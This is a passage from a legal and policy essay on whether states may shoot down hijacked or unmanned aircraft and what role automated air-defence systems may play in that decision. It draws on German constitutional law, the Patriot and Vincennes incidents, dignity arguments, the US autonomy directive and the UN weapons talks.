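Scholars excuse the doctors who saved some psychiatric patients from the Nazis by giving up others, even though the doctors worked through lists of names, so pressure alone can't be what matters. The doctors were dealing with actual people whom others were about to kill, and a programmer is not. The programmer can also decline to write the command. The theory that punishing the pilot would serve no purpose doesn't apply to officials who have months to consider a program, because a threat of punishment is much more likely to influence them.

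Some lawyers would avoid the need for an excuse. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Ethics Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, relies on "permitted risk", the idea that the law accepts the remaining dangers of a useful activity. By Wörner's account, he thinks programmers set rules to reduce overall risk, so a program that minimizes damage may even be justified. Schuster asks whether the general fall in risk means that the law should not attribute the deaths to the programmer at all. Armin Engländer is stricter, writing in a passage Mitsch quotes that manufacturers must not program a car to save its user by sacrificing someone else's life, unless that other person created the danger.

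Wohlers and Hörnle (2018), in *The Trolley Problem Reloaded*, are more willing to reconsider whether the number of lives matters. According to Wörner, they would look at individual cases and consider surveys such as the votes on *Terror*, although those votes were only about whether one pilot was guilty.

Permitted risk is a sound reason for allowing driverless cars, as Mitsch accepts. Wörner would apply it only to errors that remain after correct programming, such as when a car wrongly detects a dilemma. On that view, it might protect the makers of a system limited to empty aircraft that, despite careful testing, misclassified an occupied one as empty. It could not protect the programmers of the hypothetical system, which would be working as they intended if it killed 150 passengers to save 1,000 people.

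Legal excuse is irrelevant to the machine, because it has no conscience to be in conflict and no court would punish it. A minister who gave the order during the hijacking might be excused and go free, but officials who had approved the program a year earlier would have a much weaker claim to an excuse. An officer who switched the system on as a hijacked airliner approached would be closer to the minister's position, because the officer would have to choose between real people already in danger.

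## Machines in the engagement decision

Most automation in air defence does less than the hypothetical program, which decides and fires by itself. People still control some steps, which vary by system and range from reading the radar picture to authorising the launch. Whether their involvement makes a legal difference depends mainly on who is on board the aircraft.

### What air defence systems already do

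Between the first radar echo and the launch of a missile, a modern system can do five jobs:

- **Tracking.** It joins successive radar echoes into a track showing an aircraft's position, height, speed and heading.
- **Classification.** It compares the track with transponder replies, air routes and typical flight profiles, and labels the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown.
- **Threat ranking.** It estimates which aircraft or missile would reach a defended place first.
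- **Recommendation.** It works out which launcher could hit the target and how long the crew can wait.
- **Firing.** In some modes it launches without anyone approving the particular shot.

The crew of a Patriot battery, an American missile system that Germany also uses, can choose between a mode in which an operator must order each launch and an automatic mode in which the operator can only stop a launch. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, can carry out the whole engagement sequence without an operator. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defense secretary, as saying that the Pentagon had been using autonomous weapons "for decades, from Aegis destroyers to ship- and ground-based Phalanx defense systems".

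Guns like Phalanx show what Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls high reliability within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. Something that flies at a warship faster than sound, a few metres above the waves, is almost certainly a missile. A hijacked airliner is harder to identify from its flight path, because airliners descending towards a city are usually on their way to the airport.

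Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act alone. The radio link to a human operator may fail, events may move too fast for a person, or there may be too many machines for people to steer. None of these reasons fits a hijacked airliner very well, and all three fit a swarm of armed drones much better. An airliner is a single, fairly slow target over home territory, and officials normally have minutes rather than seconds.

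No government is known to have proposed sending uncrewed interceptors against hijacked civil aircraft or letting a system fire on one automatically, but the technology is close. In late 2025 Turkey and Australia each tested an uncrewed jet that destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Ground-based missiles have also guarded Washington for years, so a hijacked aircraft there might already be shot down without a fighter pilot.

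### When the machine is wrong and when people misread it

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found the criteria for that classification too broad and thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Ten days later, another Patriot killed an American navy pilot after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile.

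A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. It also noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. Hijacking alarms present the same problem because almost all of them are false.

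On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil transponder code, but men in the control room told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. The navy's investigators concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and that crew members under stress had distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

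The design made this mistake easier, however. The large screens did not show the aircraft's height, so an operator had to compare successive figures on a small display to see whether it was climbing. Calling this human error is fair, but a better display might have prevented it.

A human check helps against a mistake like the Patriot's only if the person has information that doesn't come from the same software. Giving the decision to the computer would have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew were wrong about something the radar had measured. It would help much less with a renegade aircraft, where the doubt is mostly about someone's intentions.

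### Four ways to divide the decision

In the standard case, a state could involve a machine in four ways. In the first, the machine advises, a minister decides and a pilot fires. Under human approval, the machine selects the aircraft and prepares the shot but fires only when a person authorises it. Under a human veto, it fires unless a person stops it in time. In the fourth, it fires on preset criteria, and nobody can intervene once it is switched on.

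| Arrangement | Who decides about this aircraft | Who can refuse | Who answers for an error | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advises | The minister | The minister, the officers and the pilot | Whoever ordered or fired the shot | Minutes |
| Human approval | The person who authorises the shot | That person | That person, and perhaps those who supplied bad data | Minutes, if the system asks early |
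| Human veto | The machine, unless someone overrules it | The supervisor, if quick enough | Whoever switched it on, and perhaps the supervisor | Whatever the countdown allows |
| Preset criteria | The machine, under rules people wrote | Nobody during the event | Whoever approved the rules and switched it on | None during the event |

The table leaves out whether the state may kill the innocent occupants at all, because in Germany the answer is no in every row. § 14(3) allowed only the defence minister to order the shot, and the judges still struck it down because they objected to the killing itself. Their objection applies whether a minister orders the shot or a computer initiates it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often treat a human decision as the safeguard that makes force acceptable, but § 14(3) required that safeguard in its strongest form and was still unlawful.

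Machines can still help with everything that comes before a shot. German officials could use software to spot an airliner that has stopped communicating sooner, guess its target, decide which buildings to clear, or plan how fighters should turn it away. These uses don't treat the passengers as objects, and they may save the passengers' lives.

Where a country allows a shootdown, even a machine's advice can affect the outcome. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a system that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force. A minister who reads "attack: 96%" on a screen cannot check the figure and has very little time to ask about it. It would be safer to show the evidence for the estimate, such as a missed frequency change or a cockpit that the fighter pilots cannot see into.

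A system that fires once a human approves looks similar to one that only advises, but it can remove the pilot. If a ground battery or an uncrewed jet fires, there is no pilot beside the airliner who might see something the minister has missed, or who would have a duty to refuse a criminal order. Cameras can show what the pilot would have seen, but the law would have to require a second person to approve the shot independently to replace the pilot's ability to refuse.

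If a system needs human approval to fire, a broken communications link or a hesitant officer prevents the launch, but if humans can only veto its shots, the same failure lets the missile launch. Suppose a system under veto made the same 999 false judgements as the officials in the earlier example. Even if its supervisors stopped 99% of those shots in time, it would destroy about ten harmless airliners and kill some 1,500 people.

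It is also harder to say who is responsible. German criminal law punishes people who fail to prevent a death they had a legal duty to prevent, and an officer supervising a weapon almost certainly has such a duty. But an officer with ten seconds to decide and a single screen could not have judged the case properly. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a person in this position was never really in control and becomes a scapegoat for design faults. Prosecutors would do better to investigate whoever set the time limit.

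If a machine applies preset criteria, only the people who write the program and the officer who switches it on can refuse. The objections to advance rules also apply to such a program.

### Where the state may shoot

The 2006 judgment does not require a human to make every engagement decision. So it does not settle whether a machine may make that decision if a country allows shooting down the aircraft, or if only attackers are aboard.

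Other laws may settle whether a machine can decide to shoot down an aircraft. Britain, France and Poland, for example, each leave that decision to particular office-holders, so a system that fired without their order would break the law even if its assessment were perfect.

Keeping a person involved also has a practical purpose when only attackers are aboard. The shot is lawful only while the attack continues and no milder means would work. An attacker can give up at the last moment, and someone has to recognise the surrender even if he is frightened and turns the aircraft clumsily.

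A computer may notice before a person does that a hijacked aircraft has changed course, and a missile already fired at the aircraft could then steer away. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) asks whether a missile should be able to abandon its mission if a child walks into the target building after launch, and thinks that preventing the harm seems just. (Devitt and Conroy are the same person.) A machine that can only cancel a shot raises few of the objections to one that can fire, though attackers might learn to fake a surrender to make it cancel.

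### Establishing that nobody is on board

The argument from dignity does not apply to an empty aircraft. The German amendment of 2026 lets the armed forces fire on one and names no one who must approve each shot, so once the ministry or the cabinet has decided to deploy them, they might be able to use a counter-drone gun in automatic mode, provided its use complies with the rules on last resort and on the people below. It is therefore essential to know that the aircraft is empty.

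Size settles many cases. A drone that weighs less than 25 kilograms, the limit for the EU's least regulated class, cannot carry an adult. A radar cannot weigh a drone, but together with a camera it can usually tell a small quadcopter from an air taxi. For anything large enough to hold a person, the authorities would need other evidence:

- **Records.** The operator may know whether anyone boarded, and staff at the airfield may have seen the aircraft leave empty.
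- **Sensors on board.** An air taxi could report seat weights, belt use and cabin pictures, unless an attacker has changed the data.
- **Inspection in flight.** A fighter or a camera drone can look through the windows but may not see everyone inside. Heat cameras are little help, because they mostly show the temperature of the metal and the windows.
- **Signals.** A call or a phone signal from the cabin suggests that someone is there, but silence proves nothing.

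Devitt's work on what weapons can know offers a useful test for this evidence. She uses Robert Nozick's idea that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a heat camera shows no people in a cargo aircraft. If it would show the same picture with three hostages in the hold, anyone relying on it does not know that the aircraft is empty, even if it is. A cabin camera passes this test as long as nobody has tampered with it.

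Attackers have good reason to tamper with the data used in these decisions. Devitt describes a combatant who relies on a data feed that an enemy has secretly taken over, but who is right by luck because the false feed happens to match the facts. A hijacker who wanted the state to kill a couple in an air taxi could send a false report of an empty cabin, so one source should not be enough. Devitt's own example is a drone that normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, leaving only the camera, the evidence may be too weak and the drone may have to withdraw.

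If doubt remains about a large aircraft, the authorities should treat it as carrying innocent people. The judges' reasons for letting doubt count against attackers do not apply to a passenger in a hacked air taxi, who did not create the doubt and cannot remove it. On a simple count of lives, the state should fire even if it knew the taxi was occupied, because two people in the taxi are far fewer than a stadium crowd. Checks for occupants matter only because the constitution forbids that comparison.

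An attacker could exploit this default by putting dummies in the seats of an empty aircraft, which would make a lawful shot look unlawful. The default also can't require certainty that an aircraft is empty, because a stowaway could be hiding in almost any large aircraft. A reasonable rule would require positive evidence from at least two independent sources. Under German criminal law, an officer who fired in the honest belief that the aircraft was empty would generally not be guilty of intentional killing, but a court could still convict the officer of negligent homicide if the mistake was careless.

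A program needs the same default. If its designers let it choose only between "occupied" and "empty", it will sometimes have to guess. They should add a third result, "unknown", that blocks the shot, and make missing data block it too.

### Whether it is undignified to be killed by a machine

Some opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to dignity, but their argument differs from the judges'. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on weapons that choose and attack people by themselves. He argued that a human being should deliberate about every decision to take a life, because a machine cannot grasp what taking a life means and its victims cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. He later extended the argument from war to policing, which is closer to the case of a renegade aircraft.

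Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, similarly concluded in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines, however accurate the machines become. He compared the decision to kill with a trial. A court has to hear reasons and be able to decide either way, and he thought that a decision to kill also requires somebody who can consider whether it is justified.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher disagrees. In a 2016 essay he argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether a human or a machine chose them, and that conventional bombs and shells already kill people who have no chance to plead. He thinks stretching dignity to cover the choice of weapon weakens the concept. Amanda Sharkey, a robotics researcher, is more sympathetic to the campaign against autonomous weapons, but in 2019 she advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone because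 people understand it in too many ways. She thought it safer to argue that machines may fail to tell civilians from fighters and may leave nobody accountable for the result.

Birnbacher's objection is strong in the case of an airliner. The passengers never meet the minister and cannot plead for their lives, whether a person or a machine launches the missile. Heyns could reply that a human decision-maker might still think of them and refuse. That is a real advantage of human decisions, but it is mostly a reason to value refusal, and the four arrangements differ in how much room they leave for it. A person on the Vincennes made the decision to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, and it is hard to see how this showed the 290 people on board any more respect than a machine's decision would have.

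The two arguments from dignity also give different answers:

| Case | The judges' argument of 2006 | Heyns and Asaro |
|---|---|---|
| A minister orders a full airliner shot down | Violates dignity | No objection on this ground |
| A machine decides to fire on a full airliner | Violates dignity | Violates dignity |
| A machine decides to fire on an aircraft with only attackers aboard | The force itself does not violate dignity | Violates dignity |
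| A machine decides to fire on an empty aircraft | No objection | No objection |

The judges' reasoning depends on whether the people on board are innocent and whether the state kills them to save others. Heyns and Asaro instead focus on who or what makes the decision to kill, so their argument protects the attackers too. A campaigner who cites the 2006 judgment against autonomous weapons in general is therefore attributing to it an argument it does not contain.

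The third case is the hardest to distinguish. The judges accepted force against attackers because it holds them responsible for their own choice. Officials can probably hold an attacker responsible through a machine when they set its criteria and send the attacker a warning. One could object that only a person can hold someone responsible, and that a machine merely reacts to a flight path. This objection is stronger if the machine has wide freedom to interpret its instructions. German courts have not yet decided the point.

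### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

A computer does not panic, and it would not have reported a climbing airliner as descending because it expected an attack. At a Red Cross conference in 2024, Conroy was asked whether autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than people do. She said this was technically possible, but she was concerned that governments and companies invest too little in the controls needed to achieve it. She also thought that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI in recent wars, and that the AI had done what they asked. Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent harm which that person intends.

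Devitt adds that a machine might assess which civilians are at risk faster and more completely than a human could, and sees this as a reason to consider using one. That is plausible for tracking, identification and predicting where wreckage would fall, which engineers can test on thousands of ordinary flights.

There have been too few real renegade aircraft to test thoroughly whether a system can recognise one. Its designers would have to train and test it largely on simulated hijackings, which reflect what they think hijackers do. A very low error rate in simulation would be weak evidence of how well the system would judge an aircraft flown by a confused student or a suicidal co-pilot.

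Fewer mistakes also wouldn't answer either argument from dignity. The judges' ban applies even if every airliner shot down is a real renegade, and Asaro's duty not to delegate doesn't depend on error rates.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring human approval of every shot, and an official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that those who authorise or operate such weapons must take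 appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Much of the directive aims to prevent accidents. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, people must be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The directive's 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, defined an unintended engagement as one that harms people or things the operators did not mean to target, including through excessive collateral damage. This safeguard would not stop a system that killed 150 passengers because its commanders had accepted those deaths in advance, since the system would be working as intended.

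The directive may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urges the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. That confusion could obscure whether a system needs human approval before it fires or will fire unless a human stops it.

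Some limits have come from the companies that supply the software. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company, in early 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### German policy and the UN talks

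Germany has no statute on autonomous weapons. The parties forming a government in 2021 agreed to reject lethal weapons that are entirely beyond human control and to work for an international ban on them. Germany and several European partners have since proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Such a ban would not cover a system with a human veto. It might not cover even a system that fired on preset criteria, since officers would write the criteria and switch the system on.

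The EU's AI Act might cover software that soldiers use against a renegade aircraft, although Conroy notes that its obligations do not apply to military use. The exemption is for systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the Act's preamble brings a military system back within its scope if someone uses it for law enforcement. The Federal Constitutional Court treats soldiers who act against a renegade aircraft as helping the police, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption does not cover their software, though no court has tested this.

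States have discussed a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that they have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2026 Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a mandate to negotiate, with a draft protocol due by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted one by 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

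But the convention works by consensus, and its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. By one campaign group's count, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

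Even a binding protocol would probably not cover the standard case, in which a state fires on a hijacked airliner over its own territory in peacetime, because the convention applies to armed conflict. Whether a machine may take part would still depend on the state's constitution, its police and criminal law, and its human rights obligations.
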